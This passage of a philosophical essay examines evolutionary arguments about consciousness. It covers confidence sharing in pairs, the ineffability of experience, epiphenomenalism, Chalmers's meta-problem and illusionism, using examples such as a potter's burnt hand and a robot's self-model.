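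Sharing confidence can do harm because confidence combines, in one number, how strong an impression is and how erratic the person's impressions usually are. For example, a hunter with poor eyesight might happen to get a vivid impression of an antelope. He honestly feels fairly sure, and his sharp-eyed companion gives his feeling the same weight as her own. If he could tell her the two facts separately, she could discount his impression properly, and the pair would never do worse than she would alone.

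To see which formula was right, Bahrami and colleagues ran a second experiment with 11 pairs and secretly added noise to one partner's display, both displays or neither. Pairs with equal noise again did better together. When the noise was unequal, there was no reliable benefit, and if one partner was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. The confidence formula predicts that a pair's advantage over its better member will be 0.71 + 0.71*r*, which is close to the line that best fitted the results, 0.74 + 0.6*r*.

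Two further experiments tested what pairs needed to benefit from working together. When 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, they did no better than their better members, although they still learned the correct answers. When 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, they still benefited. So people can put their confidence into words accurately enough to help a partner, even when they never learn whether they were right.

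This is good evidence for steps 1 and 2, although participants in the second experiment didn't know that the noise changed from trial to trial, whereas real hunters usually know who has bad eyes. *Does interaction matter?* reports a similar task in which people took account of how credible each other's confidence was. Following whoever was more confident worked just as well as discussion when partners were similarly reliable, but discussion worked better when their reliability differed, so people can convey more than a single number in conversation.

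Confidence can also mislead both partners. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) obtained the same benefit without conversation, by pairing people artificially and taking the more confident person's answer on each trial. But when most participants were wrong, this rule did worse than the better individual. In the abstract, which MindBlog (2012) reproduces, Koriat attributes this to confidence tracking the most common answer rather than the correct one. On questions about contrast, these are usually the same. If people share a bias about consciousness, as Berent thinks they do, talking to one another could make them surer of a mistake.

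### What a report leaves out

The partners had to tell each other which display they favoured and how far to trust that choice. They did not have to explain how their eyes and brains detect contrast, and the formula does not include that knowledge. It therefore predicts the same score for two vision neuroscientists as for two potters with equally good eyesight and an equally good sense of how sure they were.

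People can even be badly wrong about the process and still make useful reports. In an example from Shea and colleagues, people are wildly incorrect about which information their brains use to catch a ball, but players can still tell one another who is confident of making the catch. Shea and colleagues accept that people's accounts of their own minds "can be sketchy and inaccurate", though discussion sometimes improves them.

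The same goes for pain. The potter's sister needs to know where it hurts, how badly and what caused it, but not why brain activity hurts.

Explaining how pain works is useful because it helps people design painkillers, but for that they need to know which chemical signals indicate an injury and how to interrupt them. This is one of Chalmers's easy problems, and a solution to the hard problem would not make the painkillers work any better. Selection also could not have favoured a tendency towards pharmacology in people who had no chemistry.

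People can also communicate using concepts they share only roughly. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites studies in which the same expression of confidence meant very different things to different people, who still managed to cooperate. Some information can be shared without any concepts. For example, *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* describes how people can infer someone's confidence from the way they move. So steps 2 and 3 need weakening. The need to communicate favours concepts that are accurate about how intense, reliable and urgent a state is, and roughly the same from one person to the next.

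Graziano's attention schema theory suggests that a model of one's own attention helps in following other people's. If so, the model needs to represent only where attention is and how strong it is.

### Why experience seems impossible to describe

People often feel that the most important part of an experience is what they can't communicate. They can say that a burn throbs, but the words seem to leave out how the throbbing feels. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, try to explain this feeling without giving up physicalism. They treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability, the difficulty of putting it into words, as the amount of information lost between the experience and the report.

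Suppose a woman can tell apart 1,024 shades of colour and is equally likely to see any of them. Someone who wanted to identify the shade she saw would need the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The experience therefore contains ten bits of information. If her language has eight colour words that each cover 128 shades, hearing one of them is worth only three answers, because 2<sup>3</sup> is 8. The remaining seven bits are lost:

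information lost = information in the experience − information the word shares with it = 10 − 3 = 7 bits

In Ji and colleagues' model, people lose information about an experience even before they put it into words. Brain activity tends to settle into stable patterns called attractors, much as a ball released on a hillside rolls into one of a few hollows. Many starting points lead to the same hollow, so nobody can tell from the ball's final position exactly where it started. Ji and colleagues propose that working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at once, passes on mainly the settled pattern. Speech and later recollection depend on working memory, so they cannot recover the rest. This would explain why people sense that an experience contained more than they can now say or remember.

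When someone describes an experience, more of it gets lost if the listener's brain differs from the speaker's. Ji and colleagues use this to explain why Mary, the scientist in the black and white room, cannot learn from books what red looks like. She knows how other people's brains respond to red, but this knowledge does not make her own brain respond that way.

The model is useful because it makes indescribable experience look like an ordinary consequence of how brains and languages work. It also fits the communication reply, since a language can help people cooperate without transmitting all ten bits. Ji and colleagues caution that it "may not settle all questions relating to the explanatory gap".

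Others have made bolder claims. *Now is the time* summarises the model as showing that much of experience is elusive because information processing is limited, not because experience is beyond science. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) attributes the hard problem to lost information. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, but people can consciously report a few hundred at most. The paper proposes that people have an innate wish to be understood, and that the hard problem arises from their discomfort when so much of their experience fails to get across. This would make the puzzlement a side effect of talking, whereas Humphrey came to believe that natural selection favoured the mystery itself.

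However, lost information alone does not explain the puzzlement. Nobody can describe the position of every stone on a gravel beach, but people do not think the beach is beyond scientific explanation. Simple experiences also seem as hard to explain as rich ones. A steady hum or a plain patch of red contains much less information than the view from a hill, but philosophers usually use simple examples like these to illustrate the hard problem.

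The problem would also remain if no information were lost. Suppose the woman carries a paint catalogue with a number for each of the 1,024 shades. She can then tell someone exactly which shade she saw, conveying all ten bits. A listener who has seen the same shade knows what she means. But neither of them can explain why the brain activity that goes with shade 412 comes with that look for anyone, and Levine could still ask why it doesn't come with the look of shade 900.

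### Learning how to know one's own mind

The reply so far assumes that selection acted on genes, but Shea and colleagues left open whether explicit metacognition spread through genes or culture. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), including four of the same researchers, propose that people acquire explicit metacognition largely by learning it from others. They compare it to reading. Humans did not evolve to read, but teachers can help them do it by adapting brain systems that evolved to recognise small objects.

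On their account, a child has to learn three skills, each of which adults can help with.

The child has to tell feelings about her own thinking from other feelings, and the two are easy to mix up. For example, people's confidence in an unrelated visual task changes slightly when experimenters flash a disgusted face too briefly for them to dwell on it. Sports coaches help athletes sort out such feelings when they tell a nervous player that he is "keyed up" rather than unprepared.

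She also has to learn what the feelings mean. In one experiment, people saw a list of faces and later had to pick them out from new ones. Brighter photographs made them less accurate but more confident, presumably because the faces were easier to see and people took this ease as a sign of familiarity. But after people work with statements in which the false ones are easy to read and the true ones are hard, they start to take ease as a sign of falsehood.

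Finally, she has to learn to express the feelings in ways that others understand. If "sure" means an 85% chance of being right to one person and 75% to another, they will misjudge each other. People in the same culture generally agree on which expressions signal more confidence than others, though not on exact percentages.

Evidence from teaching and from comparisons between cultures supports this account. Lessons that train schoolchildren to set goals and question their own understanding improve their learning in reading and mathematics. When adults get feedback on their confidence in a visual task, their confidence also becomes more accurate in a memory task. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Heyes and colleagues think such cultural differences are too recent to be genetic.

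The evidence is weaker than it may look. Training can improve a skill that people would have anyway, as coaching does with running. The cultural comparisons measure how confident people are overall, not how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and Heyes and colleagues found no comparable studies of that. They accept that genes contribute, that infants may inherit a basic capacity for monitoring themselves, and that twin studies suggest genes influence how confident people tend to be. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* considers a combination of genes and cultural learning more likely than either alone, which seems the safest conclusion for now.

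If people learn many of their concepts of mind from one another, rather than inheriting them all as part of the inborn understanding that McGinn described, those concepts can change within a few generations. What helped people reproduce in the Stone Age then does not fix the concepts' limits. Someone who argues from people's present concepts that humans can never explain experience would need to show that no culture could replace those concepts with better ones.

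But moving from genetic to cultural selection does not by itself make understanding more likely. Heyes and colleagues describe cultural selection as a process in which more people copy the variants that work well. A way of talking about pain that gets injured people the right help will spread, but a correct theory of how brains produce pain will spread only if it is also useful or people value it for its own sake. So step 4 has no more support from cultural selection than from genetic selection.

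Heyes and colleagues mention another way in which cultures improve mental skills, intentional design. Unlike either kind of selection, it involves foresight. People who devise reading lessons know what they are trying to achieve, and a community of scientists can similarly set out to develop concepts that explain experience, whether or not those concepts help anyone to survive. This is the most useful part of the cultural account for opponents of mysterianism. It brings them back to the aids to thought that Vlerick and Boudry emphasise, and the same reply applies, that teaching works only on learners who are able to learn.

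### A shared word for pain

A mysterian can accept everything that Humphrey, Shea, Bahrami and Heyes claim and still hold that shared words for pain do not explain pain. If one village had a single word for pain and another had twenty, for burning, stabbing, aching and so on, people in the second village could describe their injuries more precisely, and their healers would probably do better work. But they would be no closer to knowing how a brain makes a burn hurt.

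The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle", but nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could talk about beetles successfully even if the boxes contained different things, or if some were empty.

Humphrey objected that the beetle in Wittgenstein's box has no use. Suppose each box held a pair of scissors instead. One person's may be long and brass and another's short and steel, but all of them have to cut. If experience evolved because it did something for its owners, then whatever is in each box must do the same job, and no box can be empty.

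This is a good answer to the worry that words for experience might refer to nothing, provided that experience has a function. But it guarantees only that different people's experiences have similar functions. Levine found it easy to imagine the experiences of red and green swapped. If two people had differed in this way since birth, they would call the same tomatoes red, advise each other equally well about which were ripe, and do equally well in Bahrami's experiment. Selection for communication could not favour either person, so it could not have given people concepts that capture the difference.

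Functionalists would reply that there is no difference to capture, because two people whose states play the same causal role have the same experience. If they are right, the concepts people use to predict and inform one another may already contain the start of an explanation, and scientists could fill in the details by finding the mechanisms that play these roles. If they are wrong, the concepts people need to talk about experience leave out what the hard problem is about. The usefulness of communication doesn't settle whether functionalists are right, because people would find it just as useful either way.

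## Whether evolved beliefs about experience can be trusted

When the potter tells her sister that her hand hurts, we naturally assume that she says so because it hurts. Both replies to the evolutionary argument depend on this assumption, because selection could favour accurate beliefs about experience, or shared words for it, only if experiences affect what people believe, say and do. If pain had no effects, an ancestor whose beliefs matched her pains would have gained nothing from their accuracy.

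### Pain as a steam whistle

The English biologist T. H. Huxley thought that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no effects, a view now called epiphenomenalism. In 1874 he compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which has no influence on how the engine runs. He believed the same was true of people. On this view, when a potter drops a pot and calls her sister, her nerves and muscles produce both actions and would do so even if she felt nothing.

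The American psychologist William James attacked this view in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In the later work, he admitted that it is hard to picture how a thought could move matter, and he quoted the writer Charles Mercier's challenge to imagine the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James answered that it is equally hard to imagine anything binding them. Physicists only state the laws by which molecules move, he argued, so nobody should demand a deeper explanation of how feelings affect matter.

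A century before McGinn's paper, Mercier also wrote that "most authorities believe that we never shall and never can know" what links the mind to the brain. Mercier told students that they would have overcome half their difficulties once they accepted that mind and matter are absolutely separate but always change together. James said that accepting this would mean ignoring half the difficulties.

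James's best-known objection concerns pleasure and pain. Burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating and put its head under water would live for four or five minutes. But if feelings do nothing, James could not see why burning should not be a delight and breathing an agony. Klein (2019), in *William James’s Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

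1. The pains and pleasures that go with vital processes fit what harms and helps people, in a detailed pattern that is much the same for everyone.
2. A trait with such a detailed and precise fit very probably evolved because selection favoured it.
3. Selection can favour a trait only for its effects.
4. So these pains and pleasures very probably have effects, and epiphenomenalism is very probably false.

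James knew the fit is imperfect, since many people enjoy getting drunk. But he thought the exceptions concerned experiences that are not vital or not universal. He repeated a physiologist's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

Frank Jackson gave the usual reply in 1982, that feelings could be by-products, like the whiteness of bones. On this view, selection favoured the brain states that make people pull their hands out of fires, and the pain came with them. Klein answers that James knew about by-products and had sensible ways of recognising them. James thought the fear of heights was one, because it varies enormously between people and can paralyse an animal built for climbing. By contrast, breaking a limb hurts virtually everyone more than pulling out a hair, and it does more damage. Biologists treat such a precise match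 as a sign of adaptation, as they do with the Australian triggerplant, whose flower swings a column up to dab pollen on visiting insects.

Complexity and precision alone don't show that selection acted on a trait, because a by-product can inherit them. The shadow of an oak is about as intricate as the oak, though selection never acted on shadows. James's own example is harder to answer. Suppose that feelings were reversed, so that worse burns brought greater delight. The match between injury and feeling would be just as precise, and if epiphenomenalism is true, the potter would still drop the pot and weep. An epiphenomenalist can say that the laws connecting brains to experiences happen to pair injury with pain rather than delight, but has no explanation why.

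If epiphenomenalism is true, the potter's reports could still be evidence of her pain. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, her injured nerves could cause both the pain and the words "it hurts". But on this view, selection made her words fit her injury, and whether they also fit her pain depends entirely on the laws by which nerve activity causes pain.

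### A feeling that does some work

James's argument is a good reason to think that pain has effects, but it doesn't explain what pain is. The philosopher Walter Veit defends a view close to James's in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2025). He argues that experience began as evaluation in the Cambrian period, when animals were evolving more complex bodies and had to choose between many possible actions. On his account, feeling good or bad gave them a common scale for weighing, for example, hunger against danger.

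The philosopher Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist about consciousness, worried that this account still relies on private feelings. Experiments can detect any property that affects behaviour, and scientists can define it by what it does. A theory built from such definitions would leave out anything only the subject could know about. So Frankish concludes, in a passage that Veit quotes, that "Anything irreducibly subjective will slip the net of evolutionary explanation." If the badness of pain were private in this way, selection could not have favoured it for its effects. Frankish thinks Veit sometimes writes as if an animal had a little bureau de change in its head, where something feels the value of each state and reacts to it.

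Veit replies that feeling bad is the same thing as being in a control state that coordinates the whole body for action, not something extra that an inner observer receives. On this view, the feeling has effects because the state does. If he is right, pain can cause beliefs about pain just as tigers cause beliefs about tigers, and selection can make those beliefs more accurate.

However, someone could accept that the state and the feeling are identical and still ask, as Levine does, why being in that state hurts. Veit says that science has many explanatory gaps, including in the origin of life, that nobody has to treat as mysteries. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because researchers who lack a step in the origin of life know that the missing step is some chemical process, and nobody can be as specific about what is missing from an explanation of pain. Veit can reasonably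 expect the gap to shrink as biologists learn what different feelings do for different animals, but they haven't yet shown that it will close.

Veit and Frankish also disagree about the word "qualia", which philosophers use for the felt qualities of experience. Veit wants to keep it and let science revise its meaning, as physicists did with "energy". Frankish wants to drop it, because philosophers introduced it for qualities that cannot be described in terms of what they do. McGinn could also object, as Frankish does, that a theory of control states changes the subject. Illusionists like Frankish and mysterians like McGinn can therefore agree on which qualities people think their experiences have, but disagree about whether experiences have them.

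Daichi Suzuki, another of Veit's critics, regards consciousness more as a by-product of how brains make predictions than as an adaptation. Veit argues that selection would have removed consciousness if it brought no benefit, but that follows only if it also has some disadvantage. Bones, for example, have stayed white though their colour is of no use. James's question about why burning doesn't feel good seems a better reply to Suzuki.

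### Why people would be puzzled anyway

Whatever experience is, people's brains produce what they say about it. Chalmers's meta-problem is the task of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. He counts it among the easy problems because judging and speaking are functions. He asks for an explanation that does not mention consciousness. Otherwise, one could answer that people find experience puzzling because it is puzzling, and solving the meta-problem would then require solving the hard problem first.

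To see what such an explanation might look like, Chalmers considers how one would design a robot. Suppose it has a camera and reports that there is a red square in front of it. If someone asks how it knows, it can answer that it is representing a red square. If they ask how it knows that, it has nothing to add because it has no access to the circuits that put it in this state. It will therefore treat the state as something it knows directly.

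Its self-model will also be simple. When the robot sees a red square, a long chain of causes runs from the light to its circuits, but for most purposes it needs to record only that it is aware of something red. So the model will contain a simple relation, awareness, and a simple quality, red, with no parts and no mechanism. If the robot later studies its own wiring diagram, it will find nothing that looks like either one.

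Chalmers thinks this is a promising start but sees a weakness. People also know their own beliefs directly, without seeing the mechanism, yet hardly anyone feels that no brain process could explain their belief that Canberra is in Australia. He suspects the difference is that people feel directly acquainted with their experiences, and this feeling still needs explaining. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a simple program whose reports resemble human reports about experience in some respects, though Chalmers notes its obvious limitations. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* goes further and argues that agents whose brains process sensory input by a particular method would be puzzled about experience even in a purely physical world.

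Illusionists conclude that people are in much the same position as the robot. Dennett compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, as Hoffman does with perception. Graziano thinks that the brain's rough model of its own attention leads people to believe that they have a ghostly inner awareness. Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, thinks the task is to explain why experiences seem to have qualities that they lack. With evolution added, the argument runs as follows:

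1. Selection favoured self-models that were cheap and useful, whether or not they showed how the brain works.
2. A cheap and useful self-model represents pain as a simple inner quality with no mechanism.
3. People with such a self-model would find pain inexplicable whether or not it had a quality that science could not explain.
4. So the fact that people find pain inexplicable is very weak evidence that it has such a quality.

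Mysterians can agree with step 1, which is close to their own premise that human ancestors had no use for a theory of experience. They infer that people lack the means to find the explanation, whereas illusionists infer that people have a false idea of what needs explaining. Evolutionary biology does not favour either inference.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has yet shown why a self-model would make pain seem so much stranger than belief. The conclusion is also weaker than illusionism, since very weak evidence for a quality is not evidence against it.

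Illusionists also disagree about how much of experience is illusory. Weak illusionists hold that experience exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Chalmers argues that only the strong version would get rid of the hard problem, because someone could discover that pain is physical and still not know why there is anything it is like to have it. Graziano and Humphrey have both rejected strong illusionism, and Chalmers reports that only a small minority of researchers are illusionists of any kind. *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014) describes one exception, a gathering on a sailing boat in the Arctic where the consensus was that consciousness is an illusion and Chalmers was one of three people in the official opposition.

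### A mystery that pays

In the robot's case, the puzzlement is a by-product of keeping the self-model simple. Nicholas Humphrey, who once argued that introspection evolved to help people predict one another, makes the stronger claim that selection favoured the puzzlement itself. Humphrey (2005), in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, calls consciousness a conjuring trick performed by natural selection. In his view, people who feel that they contain an inexplicable mystery think themselves and others more important, and so value their lives more. On this account, philosophers like McGinn, who declare the mystery insoluble, are reacting as the trick would lead them to.

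The claim that a sense of mystery about experience evolved because it leads people to take better care of themselves and their families needs the same kind of evidence as any other claim about an adaptation. People would have to differ in how mysterious they find experience, children would have to inherit some of the difference, and a stronger sense of mystery would have to have this effect. Twin studies could test for inheritance, and psychologists could check whether people who find experience more mysterious take fewer risks with their lives. But a correlation would not show that the sense of mystery causes the caution, because people who already love life may be more inclined to marvel at it. A sense of mystery could even make people less cautious, since someone who thinks that the mind can outlive the body might be more willing to die in battle.

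James's standards for recognising an adaptation, that it is nearly universal and does more good than harm, don't help Humphrey much. The surveys of ordinary people found mixed opinions about whether experience is mysterious at all. Humphrey could answer that people can feel that their lives are special without having an opinion about brains, but then selection favoured that feeling, and the hard problem might be a side effect of it. He also has to explain why people needed the feeling. A gazelle runs from a lion without any sense of mystery, and human ancestors already had fear and pain to keep them alive.

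One test would be to compare how mysterious different experiences seem. If the sense of mystery evolved to make life seem precious, it should be strongest in experiences such as joy and love. If it is a by-product of a simple self-model, an itch should seem just as mysterious. Philosophers' favourite examples are pains and patches of red, which fits the by-product explanation slightly better, although philosophers may choose these examples because they are simple.

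Humphrey sees a "Catch-22": to the extent that selection has put consciousness beyond rational explanation, it has also made it impossible to show that this happened. This is too pessimistic. As he points out himself, nobody can explain why 2 + 2 = 5, but a psychologist might easily explain why someone thinks so. The evidence about twins and risk-taking wouldn't require a theory of consciousness either.

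### The debunking argument

If researchers did explain why people believe that they have experiences, would anyone still have a reason to believe it? Frankish calls this the hard meta-problem. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, thinks that justifying the belief would take heavy-duty metaphysics, and that it is far less extravagant to accept that nothing is left to explain. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, turned this line of thought into a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes would have produced it whether or not it was true:

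1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People use similar arguments against belief in gods. If psychology and history can explain why people believe in gods without assuming that any exist, the believers seem to have no good reason for their belief. Beliefs about tigers don't have this problem, because people would not have acquired them or benefited from them in a world without tigers.

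Chalmers gave several replies in his 2018 paper and returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020). One reply is that an experience can be part of a belief about it. When the potter attends to her hand and thinks that it feels like *this*, the throbbing is part of what she believes. An explanation that leaves out the throbbing might account for her words, but not for her whole belief.

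He also denies that beliefs about one's own experience are justified by their causes. In his view, the potter's direct acquaintance with her pain justifies her belief, however it arose. But it is not clear how acquaintance can justify it. A zombie copy of her would claim just as firmly to be acquainted with its pain, and would be wrong. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) agrees that acquaintance is the key to the subject but finds it unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory.

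Chalmers's most useful reply is that an explanation can involve something without mentioning it. Scientists could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing light, eyes and neurons, or the movements of particles, without using the word "table". But the belief still depends on the table, which reflects the light and is made up of some of the particles. Likewise, an explanation of the potter's reports that never mentions pain might describe processes that pain causes or carries out. James's argument matters here because this reply fails if pain does nothing.

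Even so, Chalmers admits some discomfort. If the pattern of events in the brain explains everything people say about experience, and the same pattern could occur without experience, it looks lucky that what they say is true. He turns this into a second argument, that people's intuitions about consciousness are wrong because their being right would be too great a coincidence. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, formulates the problem differently and considers illusionism as one response. Natural selection can't remove the luck, because it would favour the same reports in a world of zombies. Chalmers thinks the best hope for realists is to show that experience carries out the processes behind the reports, ideally because nothing else could.

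Physicalists who believe in experience have an easier answer. If pain is a brain state, no brain can be in that state without pain, so there is no coincidence to explain. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) defends physicalism of this kind, and agrees that explaining people's intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account. On this view, the potter's belief that her hand hurts is true, and her brain state causes it, but her belief that no brain state could be pain is false. A simple self-model might explain why she holds the false belief.

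This matters for the blocking version of the evolutionary argument. Its third premise, that no explanation of a familiar kind could account for experience, relies heavily on how experience seems when people look inward. If experience would seem the same to them even if a familiar explanation were correct, the premise needs other support. McGinn offers some in his arguments about how people form concepts, but those arguments also have problems.

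### What it is for a pain to seem real

Ordinary illusions involve experience. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the person looking at it has a visual experience of a bent stick. If experience itself is the illusion, it is hard to say what the illusion consists of, because an experience of seeming to have experiences would still be an experience.

Chalmers does not think this makes strong illusionism incoherent. Illusionists can say that experience seems to exist only in the sense that people judge that it does, or are disposed to say so. His example is the visual field, which people tend to think they see in full detail right up to the edges. On a common view, this is just a false judgement, with no detailed experience behind it. Strong illusionists extend this account to all experience.

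The extension is much easier to accept for the edges of the visual field than for a burn. If the potter only judged that her hand hurt, and nothing hurt, it is unclear why she should want cold water. An illusionist can reply that her brain registers damage and drives her to treat it, and that wanting cold water is nothing more than this. Many people will think this reply leaves out the pain.

That is in effect Chalmers's argument against strong illusionism. People sometimes feel pain, strong illusionism implies that nobody does, and so it is false. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain, not his finding it obvious. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that his argument fails because its defenders can't show that the crucial premise has the support it needs. Neither side seems to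 have a decisive argument. Chalmers finds the illusionist's side more interesting, and thinks neither side has yet answered the charge of absurdity.

People also resist illusionism about pain far more than illusionism about colour. Many accept that colours, as they appear, are not on the surfaces of objects. The philosopher François Kammerer suggests that people understand an illusion as something that affects them just as the real thing would. On that understanding, being under an illusion of pain would mean feeling pain, so the idea of an illusory pain sounds contradictory. Chalmers replies that people resist just as strongly when told simply that they have no experiences, without the word "illusion". So illusionists still have to explain why the belief in experience, which they consider false, is so hard to give up.

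In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) adds the practical objection that strong illusionism undermines the moral concerns of people who hold it. If nobody feels pain, it is harder to say why the sister should fetch the water. This is a reason to be careful about spreading the theory, but not evidence that it is false.

### "It can't be just nerves"

Suppose a woman with a burnt hand listens to a neurologist describe everything that happens between her skin and her brain. She says this can't be all there is to it, because her hand *hurts*.

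| | Is there more to her pain than the neurologist described? | Why does she insist that there is? |
|---|---|---|
| **Mysterian** | Yes, a natural property of her brain that no human can discover | She feels the pain, and nobody can see how her brain produces it |
| **Illusionist** | Nothing of the kind she has in mind | Her self-model represents a simple inner quality that does not exist |
| **Realist who expects a solution** | Yes, something that science has not yet explained | She feels the pain, and the explanation is unfinished |

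Each view predicts what she says. If each makes it 95% likely, hearing her say it should not change how probable anyone thinks the views are. Her statement therefore doesn't favor illusionism or mysterianism over its rivals, although illusionists sometimes treat other people's disbelief as confirmation of their theory, and mysterians treat people's bafflement as support for theirs.

Her remark contains two claims, that her hand hurts and that the pain is more than nerve activity. As in the potter's case, selection would have favoured being right about the first but not about the second. A realist can accept the first claim and leave the second open. Strong illusionists have to reject both, unless "hurts" means only that her brain is registering damage and trying to stop it. Mysterians don't need the strongest form of the second claim, since McGinn thinks the explanation lies in some natural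 property of the brain. But she senses that the neurologist's kind of explanation could never be enough, and mysterians do need that sense to be more than an effect of how her brain describes itself.

Colin Klein and Andrew Barron, a philosopher and a biologist, are more hopeful. As materialists, they argue that the same interventions that resolve the hard problem should also resolve the meta-problem. Learning what to change in a brain to change an experience would also show scientists why experience seems so arbitrary. It is less clear that resolving the meta-problem would resolve the hard problem. If a drug took away only the woman's puzzlement, she would still wince and ask for cold water, but the neurologist's account would now satisfy her. An illusionist would say that the drug had corrected a mistake, and a mysterian would say that it had stopped her from noticing a real question, so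 the drug would not settle their disagreement. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that work on the meta-problem will probably not make the hard problem any easier.
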